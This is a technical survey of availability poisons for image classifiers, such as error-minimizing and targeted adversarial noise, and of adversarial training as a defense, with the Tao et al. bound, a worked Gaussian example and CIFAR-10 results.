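# Adversarial training as a defense against availability poisons, and the poisons that defeat it

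## Availability poisons and adversarial training

An availability poison is a set of small changes to correctly labeled training data, designed to make a model trained on that data do badly on unaltered test data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a poisoned photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" and looks the same to a person. Adversarial training undoes much of the harm, although researchers developed it to defend against inputs altered after training, when the model is in use.

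Two better-known attacks also work by altering the training data. A targeted poison makes the model misclassify a few test inputs that the attacker chose in advance. A backdoor makes it misclassify any input that carries a particular trigger, such as a small printed pattern. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) reports that both usually need to alter less than 10% of the training set. An availability poison aims to lower accuracy on all clean test data, and it needs to alter far more of the training set.

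### Who poisons and who trains

The poisoner alters a dataset and releases it. The trainer collects the data and trains a new model from scratch. The poisoner may be a saboteur who wants a rival's model to fail, but in most papers it is a data owner who wants to publish pictures without letting strangers train on them. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gave this use its name. The paper's example is a person who adds invisible noise to selfies before uploading them, so that a face recognition system trained on the uploads cannot recognize that person later. A social media company could do the same for all its users.

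The poisoner in this setting is the data owner, who has full control over their own images until release but no control over anything else, including training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, add that the poisoner does not know the trainer's network architecture, starting weights or training routine. The poisoner therefore computes the noise on their own network, the crafting model, and the noise usually carries over to other networks. Huang and colleagues computed noise on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and it did nearly as much harm to DenseNet-121, which has a quite different design. The trainer has no clean copy of the poisoned images but moves second, and can use any training method, including one invented after the release.

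The changes have to stay too small to notice. Researchers usually limit their size in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and call the limit the poison radius, $\varepsilon_p$. A digital image stores each pixel as three color values between 0 and 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The usual radius of 8/255 therefore lets the poisoner move each color value by at most 8 steps up or down, about 3% of the range. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so the poisoner may shift all 3,072 values in an image from CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark for this work (50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes).

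### Two ways to compute the noise

Standard training adjusts a model's weights to minimize the loss, a measure of how badly the model's outputs fit the labels, on the data as given. Ideally, the poisoner would choose the noise that makes this training produce the worst possible model. Nobody solves that problem directly for neural networks because, as Fowl and colleagues explain, each small adjustment of the noise would require completing a whole training run and differentiating through it. Two substitutes have become standard.

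Huang and colleagues proposed error-minimizing noise (EM). Write $f_\theta$ for a network with weights $\theta$, $L$ for the loss, and $\delta_i$ for the noise added to image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. EM noise solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Both minimizations lower the loss. The procedure trains the crafting model for a few steps, then adjusts the noise on each image to lower the loss further, and repeats until the model's error rate on the noisy images falls below a set threshold. The noise is meant to leave the trainer's network nothing to learn. A network updates its weights using the gradient of the loss, and once the noise alone brings the loss near zero, hardly any gradient remains for learning what a dog looks like. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.77% test accuracy after training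 on clean images and 19.93% after training on EM images, where guessing would score 10%.

Error-maximizing noise goes in the opposite direction. The poisoner first trains a crafting model on clean data, freezes its weights $\theta^*$, and computes adversarial examples against it, which are images altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. The poisoned images keep their original labels. In the untargeted form the noise on each image solves

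$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

and in the targeted form, which later papers call TAP (targeted adversarial poisoning), it solves

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_p} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

Here $g$ is a fixed permutation of the labels that maps no label to itself, so every dog image might be pushed toward "cat" and every cat image toward some other class. Fowl and colleagues reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25% with untargeted noise and 7.25% with targeted noise. The difference was much larger on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Untargeted noise reduced accuracy there from 66.56% to 36.63%, while targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. They suspect that untargeted attacks push most images toward a handful of classes, so the added patterns are less useful for telling classes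 apart and the network ignores them.

Huang and colleagues had reported that error-maximizing noise fails when the poisoner computes it separately for each image. They took 20 optimization steps per image, while Fowl and colleagues took 250 and also simulated the trainer's random crops and flips. Whether or not these differences explain the conflicting results, Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024) reproduced the later one in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, measuring 9.5% and 9.6% for the two forms.

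Fowl and colleagues explain the below-chance accuracy with a distinction that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019. Robust features are patterns in an input that help to predict its label and survive small perturbations, such as an animal's outline. Non-robust features also help to predict the label, in both training and clean test data, but a small perturbation can reverse them. An adversarial attack that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds the non-robust features of cats to the image. Since the image is still labeled "dog", the trainer's network learns to associate these cat features with dogs, and it later classifies real cats as dogs.

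Two experiments support this account. When the targeted attack had perturbed images of one class toward a second, networks trained on the poison tended to mistake the second class for the first. And when Fowl and colleagues gave each untargeted poison image the label that the crafting model assigned to it, test accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, which suggests that the images contained usable information about the classes but were paired with the wrong labels. A trainer cannot use this relabeling as a defense, because it requires the crafting model, which must be trained on clean data.

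### The noise as a shortcut

EM and error-maximizing noise push the loss in opposite directions, but a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, can fit most or all of the labels from either kind of noise alone. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave each noise pattern the label of its image and trained a linear model on the noise without the images. Training accuracy was 100% for EM noise and targeted error-maximizing noise, and 91.5% for untargeted error-maximizing noise. The same kind of model reached 49.9% on the clean images. The EM result also corrects a guess by Huang and colleagues that EM noise computed image by image had no explicit correlation with the label.

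Availability poisons can be explained as a case of shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to learn whatever pattern predicts the labels most easily. A known example is a network that recognizes cows by the grass behind them. In poisoned data, the noise predicts the labels more easily than the content does, so the network learns the noise and neglects the content. It then has little to go on when it classifies clean test images, which contain no noise.

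To check that an easy pattern is enough to do the damage, Yu and colleagues generated one without a network or optimization. They drew random points clustered around the corners of a high-dimensional cube, with one corner per class, spread each coordinate over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, scaled the result down and added it to the images. This took under three seconds for all of CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 13.54% test accuracy. (This test limited the overall size of the noise, in the $\ell_2$ norm, so single pixels could change more than in the other attacks.) Without the patches, ordinary random cropping and flipping during training kept test accuracy high.

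An easy pattern linked to the labels is therefore enough to ruin standard training, but it does not fully explain error-maximizing noise. A network that had learned only such a pattern should perform near chance on clean images, as it did with the synthetic noise. With error-maximizing noise, networks instead scored 6 or 7% and systematically swapped classes, which suggests that they had learned real features under the wrong labels.

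### How much of the data must carry the noise

The figures so far come from training sets in which every image carries noise, the usual experimental setting. The poisons' effect depends heavily on this. Wang and colleagues tested variants of both kinds of noise, computed with stronger random crops and color changes so that the poisons would also harm networks that learn without labels. The table gives the test accuracy of standard training on CIFAR-10 as the poisoned share falls. Accuracy on entirely clean data was 95.5%.

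| Poison (variants by Wang and colleagues) | 100% poisoned | 95% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 18.9 | 75.6 | 82.2 | 87.6 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 9.2 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 29.7 | 84.2 | 89.2 | 91.2 |

Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, and that many clean ones were enough to bring the model most of the way back.

This is close to defeat for a saboteur, but a data owner may see it differently, because they care whether their own pictures helped the trainer. Huang and colleagues measured this by also training on the clean portion alone. With 80% of the images poisoned by plain EM noise, training on the mixed set gave 86.85% accuracy and training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the 40,000 poisoned images added about two and a half points. Fowl and colleagues found that error-maximizing images added three points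 when a tenth of the data was clean, and nothing when half of it was.

Clean data also help only the classes they belong to. When Yu and colleagues put EM noise on every training image of a single CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. Huang and colleagues protected the pictures of 50 people out of 10,575 in a face recognition test. The model's accuracy on clean photographs was 16% for those 50 people and 86% for everyone else. Someone who can treat all of their own pictures therefore gets some protection even in a mostly clean dataset, though one untreated album could remove it.

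A larger radius alone does not make ordinary poisons effective when some of the training data is clean. Yu and Sakuma tested them at 25/255, about three times the customary limit, and leaving a fifth of CIFAR-10 clean still raised accuracy from 19.2% to 90.9% under EM noise and from 8.2% to 87.2% under TAP. They designed their own method for trainers who mix in clean data. They choose the noise so that a network trained on the mixture ends up with weights close to those of a network trained on wrong labels. With 80% of the images poisoned, this method held accuracy to 60.2% at 25/255, but at 8/255 the model still reached 90.9%.

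### Adversarial training

Finding clean data is one way out for the trainer, but they may have none. Adversarial training changes how the model learns from the poisoned data itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Instead of minimizing the loss on each example as it stands, the trainer minimizes the loss on the worst version of the example within a training radius $\varepsilon_a$:

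$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_a} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from the image or from a random point near it, PGD repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

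The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising each color value would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon_a$ from the original back within that limit. After a few such steps, the trainer updates the weights on the altered image and goes on to the next batch. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around the same image, the final losses were close together, which suggests, but does not prove, that PGD reaches about the highest loss that any gradient-based search would find.

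Poisoners use the same step to craft their noise. With a plus sign and a frozen crafting model, it produces untargeted error-maximizing noise, and with a minus sign it produces error-minimizing (EM) noise. Training on an error-maximizing poison differs from adversarial training, even though the model sees adversarial examples in both cases. Fowl and colleagues point out that the poison stays fixed, so a network can memorize it. Adversarial training computes fresh perturbations against the network's current weights, so the network has to classify a whole neighborhood of each image correctly.

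Papers on the subject report two kinds of accuracy. Natural accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, usually PGD, alters each input within a stated radius. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model against a strong iterative attack. An ordinary availability poison is designed to lower natural accuracy.

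Adversarial training should help for a geometric reason. A poisoned image lies within $\varepsilon_p$ of its clean original, so if $\varepsilon_a$ is at least as large as $\varepsilon_p$, the inner maximization can subtract the poison. A network that relied on the poison would then have a high loss, so it has to learn robust features instead, which the poisoner could not remove without visibly changing the image. EM noise has a further weakness. It lowers the loss on the poisoned image, but, as *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out, perturbing that image again can still raise the loss considerably, which gives the network something to learn. In experiments, adversarial training does restore most of the lost accuracy, and a bound proved in 2021 supports the geometric argument.

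## The 2021 bound: adversarial loss on poisoned data limits error on clean data

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) turned the geometric argument into a theorem by proving that a model's adversarial loss on the poisoned data is an upper bound on its ordinary loss on the clean data. Adversarial training lowers this adversarial loss, and the trainer can estimate it without any clean images.

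The theorem compares two quantities. The natural risk of a classifier $f$ on a data distribution $D$ is its expected loss on unchanged inputs, and its adversarial risk at radius $\varepsilon$ is its expected worst-case loss when each input may move by up to $\varepsilon$:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],\qquad R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon}(f,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

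Write $\hat D$ for the poisoned version of $D$. If the poison moves no input by more than $\varepsilon_p$ and changes no label, and if $\varepsilon_a\ge\varepsilon_p$, then every classifier $f$ satisfies

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon_a}(f,\hat D).$$

Tao and colleagues use the same radius for the poisoner and the trainer. A larger training radius only adds perturbations to the set being maximized over, so the inequality still holds. The inequality doesn't depend on how the poisoner computed the noise, which crafting model they used or how many images they altered.

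### The proof, one image at a time

Let $\hat x_i=x_i+\delta_i$ be a poisoned image, with $\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon_p$. The trainer looks for the highest loss among all points within $\varepsilon_a$ of $\hat x_i$. The clean image is $\hat x_i-\delta_i$, which is at most $\varepsilon_p$ away, so it is one of those points. The maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any one member, and therefore

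$$L(f(x_i),y_i)=L(f(\hat x_i-\delta_i),y_i)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon_a}L(f(\hat x_i+\delta),y_i).$$

Averaging over all the images gives the bound for the training set.

Suppose a color value was 100 in the clean photograph and the poisoner raised it to 108. A trainer with a radius of 8/255 searches values from 100 to 116, which just includes the original. With a radius of 4/255, the trainer searches only 104 to 112. This range excludes the original, so the adversarial loss no longer limits the loss on the clean image.

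### The same result for distributions

Matching each poisoned image with its original is enough to prove the bound for a fixed training set. Tao and colleagues prove a more general statement about distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance.

Wasserstein distances measure how far one has to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into another. A plan for the move, called a coupling, is a joint distribution $\gamma$ over pairs $(z,\hat z)$ in which the first members follow $D$ and the second members follow $\hat D$. The more familiar Wasserstein distances average the length of the moves. The ∞-Wasserstein distance instead takes the longest move in a plan (ignoring any set of moves with probability zero) and looks for the plan that keeps this longest move as short as possible:

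$$W_\infty(D,\hat D)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\ c(z,\hat z).$$

The usual limit on a poison applies to each image separately, so the longest move is the one to control. If a poisoner moved 1% of the images by a distance of 1 and left the rest alone, the longest move would be 1 but the average would be only 0.01. Tao and colleagues set the cost $c$ between two labeled examples to the distance between their inputs if the labels agree and to infinity if they differ. A finite distance therefore means the poisoner changed no labels.

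Their theorem in full is

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,D)\ \le\ \max_{D':\,W_\infty(\hat D,D')\le\varepsilon}R_{\text{nat}}(f,D')\ =\ R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon}(f,\hat D).$$

The inequality follows from symmetry, since if $\hat D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $D$, then $D$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat D$, and the clean distribution is one of the candidates in the maximum. The equality means that moving each point of $\hat D$ separately to its worst position produces the worst nearby distribution. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves this for a finite dataset. Any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the data spreads the probability of each data point inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, so its expected loss cannot exceed the average of the worst losses in those balls. Moving every point to its worst position achieves this average.

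The defense needs only half of the equality, that the adversarial risk is at least the maximum over distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves this half in a few lines, for a loss that counts errors, by applying the image-by-image argument to each pair in a coupling. The other half requires some regularity. For example, *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) assumes that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, Pydi and Jog (2022) warn that published definitions of adversarial risk differ in subtle ways and that some aren't rigorous. Tao and colleagues take the equality from earlier work. They mix up the clean and poisoned distributions in the lemma in their appendix, but this looks like a misprint and doesn't affect the theorem.

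The full equality also shows that a trainer who knows only the poisoned data and the radius cannot get a tighter bound. For any classifier, some distribution within the radius has a natural risk equal to the adversarial risk, and the trainer cannot rule out that this was the clean distribution. Adversarial training therefore searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case natural risk over all the clean distributions the poisoner could have started from. A trainer who also knew, for instance, what unpoisoned photographs usually look like might do better.

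### How good the guarantee is

The bound is useful only if the trainer can make the adversarial loss on the poisoned data small. The theorem holds for every classifier, but if that loss is high enough, the bound allows any accuracy on clean data. The poisoner has some influence over how low the loss can go.

The triangle inequality limits that influence. The following argument needs only the definitions and does not come from a published source. A point within $\varepsilon_a$ of the poisoned image is within $\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p$ of the clean image. The worst loss near the poisoned image is therefore no higher than the worst loss in the larger ball around the clean one. This holds for every classifier, so it also holds for the best one:

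$$\min_f R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon_a}(f,\hat D)\ \le\ \min_f R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p}(f,D).$$

Suppose that the trainer finds the classifier $\hat f$ with the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Combining this inequality with the theorem gives

$$R_{\text{nat}}(\hat f,D)\ \le\ \min_f R_{\text{adv}}^{\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p}(f,D).$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the inequality means that the natural accuracy of $\hat f$ is at least the best robust accuracy any classifier could reach on clean data at radius $\varepsilon_a+\varepsilon_p$. When both radii are the customary 8/255, this lower bound is the best robust accuracy at 16/255.

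On CIFAR-10 that figure is low. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, compares four methods. At a radius of 16/255, the most robust reached 29% robust accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack and 61% natural accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 26% robust accuracy for another fast method on a larger network, measured with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines several attacks.

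Slower training and bigger models would probably raise these numbers somewhat. At 8/255, where the methods in *SORA* reach at most 49% against PGD, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust models that reach up to 64% against AutoAttack. The numbers may also have a ceiling, because a change of 16/255 can start to alter what a picture shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) therefore measures robustness at 12/255 and 16/255 mainly with attacks that tend to leave the content recognizable to a person.

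So the proof alone guarantees about 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The robust models in *VanillaBench* have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%. The theorem therefore does not rule out a poison that stays within the training radius and still lowers an adversarially trained model's clean accuracy by fifty percentage points.

This doesn't mean that such a poison exists, since a model can have a high adversarial loss and still have good natural accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, which involves no poison, the robust accuracies at 8/255 run from 27% to 64%, far below the natural accuracies of the same group of models. Predicting natural accuracy from the adversarial loss would give a badly wrong estimate there.

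The loss function also weakens the bound slightly. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network misclassifies an image, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average adversarial loss of 0.2 on the poisoned data would guarantee an error rate of at most 29% on the clean versions of those images, while a loss above 0.69 would guarantee nothing.

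### A worked example

Tao and colleagues also analyze a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two equally common classes are labeled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input consists of $d+1$ numbers drawn independently from normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first number has mean $y$ and the others have mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. The first number is a robust feature, because a small change can't reverse its relation to the label. The rest are non-robust features, each nearly useless alone for predicting the label, but the sum of thousands of them can give a classifier a good deal of information about it.

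The poisoner may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon=2\eta$. Tao and colleagues consider two poisons that leave the robust feature unchanged. The reversing poison shifts every non-robust feature against the label, changing its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The reinforcing poison shifts every non-robust feature toward the label, changing its mean to $3\eta y$. These poisons roughly correspond to error-maximizing and error-minimizing (EM) noise, respectively.

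With enough data, standard training finds the best classifier for whatever distribution it sees. Here that is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the best weight for each feature is proportional to its mean. A classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \mu=(1,\eta,\dots,\eta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the reversing poison the learned weights are $(1,-\eta,\dots,-\eta)$, so each non-robust feature counts against the right answer. After the reinforcing poison they are $(1,3\eta,\dots,3\eta)$, so the classifier trusts these features three times as much as it should.

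Adversarial training changes the weights by a simple rule. Let $m$ be the vector of means in the training data for the class $y=+1$. An attacker who may change each number by up to $\varepsilon_a$ will push every feature against the classifier, which lowers the score for the correct class by $\varepsilon_a\|w\|_1$, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights. The robust accuracy on the training distribution is therefore

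$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot m-\varepsilon_a\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights that maximize this expression are proportional to

$$w_i=\operatorname{sign}(m_i)\,\max\big(|m_i|-\varepsilon_a,\,0\big).$$

In other words, the robust classifier shrinks every mean toward zero by $\varepsilon_a$ and drops any feature whose mean was smaller than that. (Tao and colleagues derive the weights for their two poisons separately, and this rule reproduces both results. They consider only linear classifiers because the nonlinear problem is much harder.)

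With $\varepsilon_a=2\eta$, the rule drops all the features that the reversing poison changed, because their means have size $\eta$. The classifier then depends only on the robust feature. Under the reinforcing poison, the rule reduces means of $3\eta$ to $\eta$, which happens to be the true value, and reduces the robust feature's mean from 1 to $1-2\eta$.

The table gives natural accuracy in percent for $\eta=0.01$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_a=0.02$, calculated from these formulas.

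| Training data | Training method | $d=10{,}000$ | $d=40{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Standard | 92.1 | 98.7 |
| Clean | Adversarial | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Reversing poison | Standard | 50.0 | 9.0 |
| Reversing poison | Adversarial | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Reinforcing poison | Standard | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Reinforcing poison | Adversarial | 92.1 | 98.7 |

Under standard training, the reversing poison reduces the classifier's accuracy to chance with 10,000 non-robust features and to 9% with 40,000. More features lower accuracy further because each one adds a little evidence for the wrong class. Adversarial training restores accuracy to 84.1%, the same as it reaches with clean training data. The poison therefore has no effect under adversarial training, and the remaining gap to 92.1% or 98.7% is due entirely to adversarial training itself. A fair measurement of a poison's effect on adversarially trained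 models should thus compare their accuracy with the clean AT baseline, which is the accuracy of a model adversarially trained on clean data at the same radius.

The rule also shows why no other poison within the radius could make this trainer use a feature in reverse. Part of the perturbation must cancel the feature's original mean, so the reversed mean is always smaller than $\varepsilon_p$. The trainer drops every feature whose mean is at most $\varepsilon_a$, which includes all the reversed ones. With $\varepsilon_a=0.005$, half of each reversed mean would survive, and accuracy would be 67% with 10,000 features and 24% with 40,000. A training radius of 0.01, half the poison radius, would be just enough against this poison, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

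With 10,000 features, adversarial training on the reinforcing poison gives 92.1% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for adversarial training on clean data. On clean data, adversarial training discards the non-robust features because they are too weak to stay predictive under attack, but the poison strengthens them enough that it keeps them. For each unit of weight on the robust feature, the ideal classifier gives each non-robust feature a weight of 0.01. On the reinforcing poison, standard training gives each a weight of 0.03, and adversarial training gives each about 0.0102.

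In this example the bound is nearly exact. Under the reversing poison, the trained classifier's robust accuracy on the poisoned data is 83.6%, so the theorem guarantees at least that much clean accuracy, and the actual clean accuracy is 84.1%. The triangle inequality gives a slightly lower floor of 83.1%. This is the robust accuracy of the best linear classifier on clean data at the combined radius of 0.04, and that classifier uses only the robust feature. The guarantee is strong here because the robust feature has a mean of 1, fifty times the radius. CIFAR-10 evidently has no such feature, or robust accuracy at 16/255 would be much higher.

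The example accounts better for error-maximizing noise than for EM noise. With these settings, the reinforcing poison lowers the accuracy of standard training by at most about 3.5 points at any value of $d$, whereas EM noise lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 75 points. The reinforcing poison only exaggerates features that already predict the correct label in clean data, while EM noise can add shortcuts that clean images lack. The optimal classifier in the example has no preference for easy patterns, so the example shows how adversarial training corrects an overweighted feature but not how much harm a shortcut does.

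### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem works with any measure of distance, but the trainer's ball must contain the poisoner's changes under that same measure. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset in which each input is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Both halves predict the label, but networks learn the digit and ignore the photograph. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.3 over the whole input, but accuracy with random digits was still about 50%, no better than chance. A change of 0.3 is probably too small to erase a white digit on a black background. When Tao and colleagues let the digit half change completely and kept the photograph fixed, accuracy on the same test rose to between 89% and 91%. They could do this because they knew the digit was the shortcut. A trainer who doesn't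 know what the poisoner did has to guess, and later poisons use changes that no small $\ell_\infty$ ball contains.

The theorem also gives no bound if the radius is too small, while a radius that is too large raises the adversarial loss and loosens the bound. If only a few images lie outside the ball, however, the guarantee weakens gradually. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that when data have shifted by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\mu$, the error rate on the shifted data is at most the adversarial error rate at radius $R$ plus $\mu/R$. The extra term allows for points that moved further than $R$, which can make up at most a share $\mu/R$ of the data if the average move is $\mu$. This is little help against an ordinary availability poison, which tends to use its full allowance on every image. If every image moved by 16/255 and the trainer used a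 radius of 8/255, the extra term would be 2, and the bound would be uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The theorem also concerns the exact worst case, which PGD only approximates, so the loss the trainer sees may be lower than the one in the theorem. The gap can be large. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a model trained at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 51.3% against 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% against AutoAttack. Training with a single gradient step can fail completely. At 16/255, a network trained with the simplest one-step method learned to resist only the step used in training, and it classified 74.6% of unchanged images correctly but none under AutoAttack.

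For the defense, though, the approximation only has to find a point in the ball where the loss is at least as high as at the clean image. The proof then holds with the approximate loss in place of the exact one. The trainer can't check whether the approximation has found such a point, since they don't know where in the ball the clean image is, but this is a much weaker requirement than solving the maximization. For a firmer guarantee, Tao and colleagues suggest replacing PGD with certified training, which uses a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

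Even with an exact search, the bound is useful only if the adversarial loss on the poisoned data is low, which the theorem does not guarantee. Poisons from 2023 exploit this by making the classes harder to separate robustly while keeping their perturbations within the training radius.

The image-by-image proof covers only the clean originals of the training images. Good accuracy on other clean images requires the model to generalize. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for an analysis of the generalization error. Their distributional version avoids the problem by treating the poisoned dataset as a sample from a poisoned distribution. That assumption suits a trainer who shuffles the examples, as is usual for deep networks. Tao and colleagues note that it may fail if the trainer treats the data as a sequence, because a poisoner could then exploit the order of the examples.

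The theorem bounds only natural risk. A model can satisfy the bound and still be easy to fool at test time, so the theorem does not protect against a poisoner who wants to lower robust accuracy. Extending the argument to attacked test images would require the trainer's ball to cover the poison and the test-time attack together, which doubles the necessary radius when the two are the same size.

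## Tests on poisons not built to resist adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 the theorem guarantees only about 30% accuracy, but adversarial training has done far better in practice. Against poisons not designed to resist it, adversarial training usually comes within a few points of its accuracy on clean data.

### Six poisons at a radius of 8/255

Tao and colleagues tested the defense on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks and six poisons, all with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. One poison, L2C ("learning to confuse"), came from Ji Feng and colleagues, who in 2019 were the first to show that availability poisons work on deep networks. L2C tackles the poisoner's full problem by training an autoencoder network to generate noise for each image, so that a classifier trained on the poisoned images performs as badly as possible. Training the autoencoder took more than five days of computing for CIFAR-10.

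Tao and colleagues devised the other five, P1 to P5, as quick heuristics. P1 to P4 use a crafting model trained in the standard way on clean data. P1 is essentially TAP, and pushes each image toward a wrong class that depends only on its true class. P2 pushes each image further toward its own class. P3 and P4 work like P1 and P2, but add the same pattern to every image in a class. P5 adds a random pattern for each class, which needs no crafting model and takes about six seconds.

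The table gives natural accuracy in percent. The "random noise" column is for networks trained on images with uniform random noise of up to 8/255, and the last column compares adversarial training on the poison with adversarial training on clean data.

| Poison | Standard training | Random noise | Adversarial training | Difference from clean AT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62 | 94.26 | 85.18 | – |
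| L2C | 15.76 | 17.10 | 82.84 | −2.34 |
| P1 (wrong class, per image) | 15.70 | 17.32 | 84.18 | −1.00 |
| P2 (own class, per image) | 61.35 | 63.36 | 86.74 | +1.56 |
| P3 (wrong class, shared pattern) | 9.40 | 10.52 | 86.37 | +1.19 |
| P4 (own class, shared pattern) | 13.58 | 14.37 | 83.18 | −2.00 |
| P5 (random shared pattern) | 10.12 | 27.56 | 84.57 | −0.61 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by 77 points under P3 and by 25 points under P2, the weakest poison. All six results are within 2.4 points of the clean AT baseline, and two are above it. The table has no error margins, so some of these small differences may be variation between training runs.

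Random noise of the same size raised accuracy by about two percentage points or less, except against P5. The defense requires a nearby image with at least as high a loss as the clean original, and a random shift of 3,072 color values will rarely be in a direction that has much effect on the network.

P2 resembles the reinforcing poison in the worked example because it strengthens whatever a model trained on clean data already uses to recognize the class. Like that poison, it did relatively little harm under standard training, and under adversarial training it led to higher accuracy than clean data did. EM noise does much more damage than P2, probably because EM trains its crafting model on the noisy images, so the noise can create new shortcuts.

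Tao and colleagues repeated the test with two variants of adversarial training. GAIRAT gives some training examples more weight than others, and FAT starts with milder perturbations and makes them harder as training proceeds. Under both, training on P2 again gave higher accuracy than training on clean data, by 0.8 and 1.6 points. FAT had the highest accuracy on five of the six poisons, and Tao and colleagues call its results better overall. But FAT also had the highest accuracy on clean data, 87.43%. The six poisons lowered its accuracy by an average of 1.3 points from that baseline, compared with 0.5 for ordinary PGD training and 0.3 for GAIRAT. FAT's advantage therefore comes from the fact that it lowers clean accuracy less than the other methods do, not from removing more of the poison.

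The defense also worked in the other settings they tried. They computed noise on one network, VGG-16, and trained four others on the poisoned data. Adversarial training substantially improved natural accuracy in every case, though P5 didn't harm DenseNet-121 even under standard training, perhaps because that network is less prone to learning random patterns. Adversarial training also helped on a two-class subset of ImageNet with a poison radius of 0.1, about 25/255, and with networks that learn without class labels by predicting how far an image has been rotated. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, adding clean images improved adversarial training further, so a trainer can combine the two defenses.

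### Radii that are too small or too large

A trainer who doesn't know the poison radius has to guess a training radius. Tao and colleagues studied the effect of this guess using poisons with a radius of 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the poisoner spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this radius allows about 2.3 steps out of 255 in each color value, but the poisoner may also change fewer values by more.

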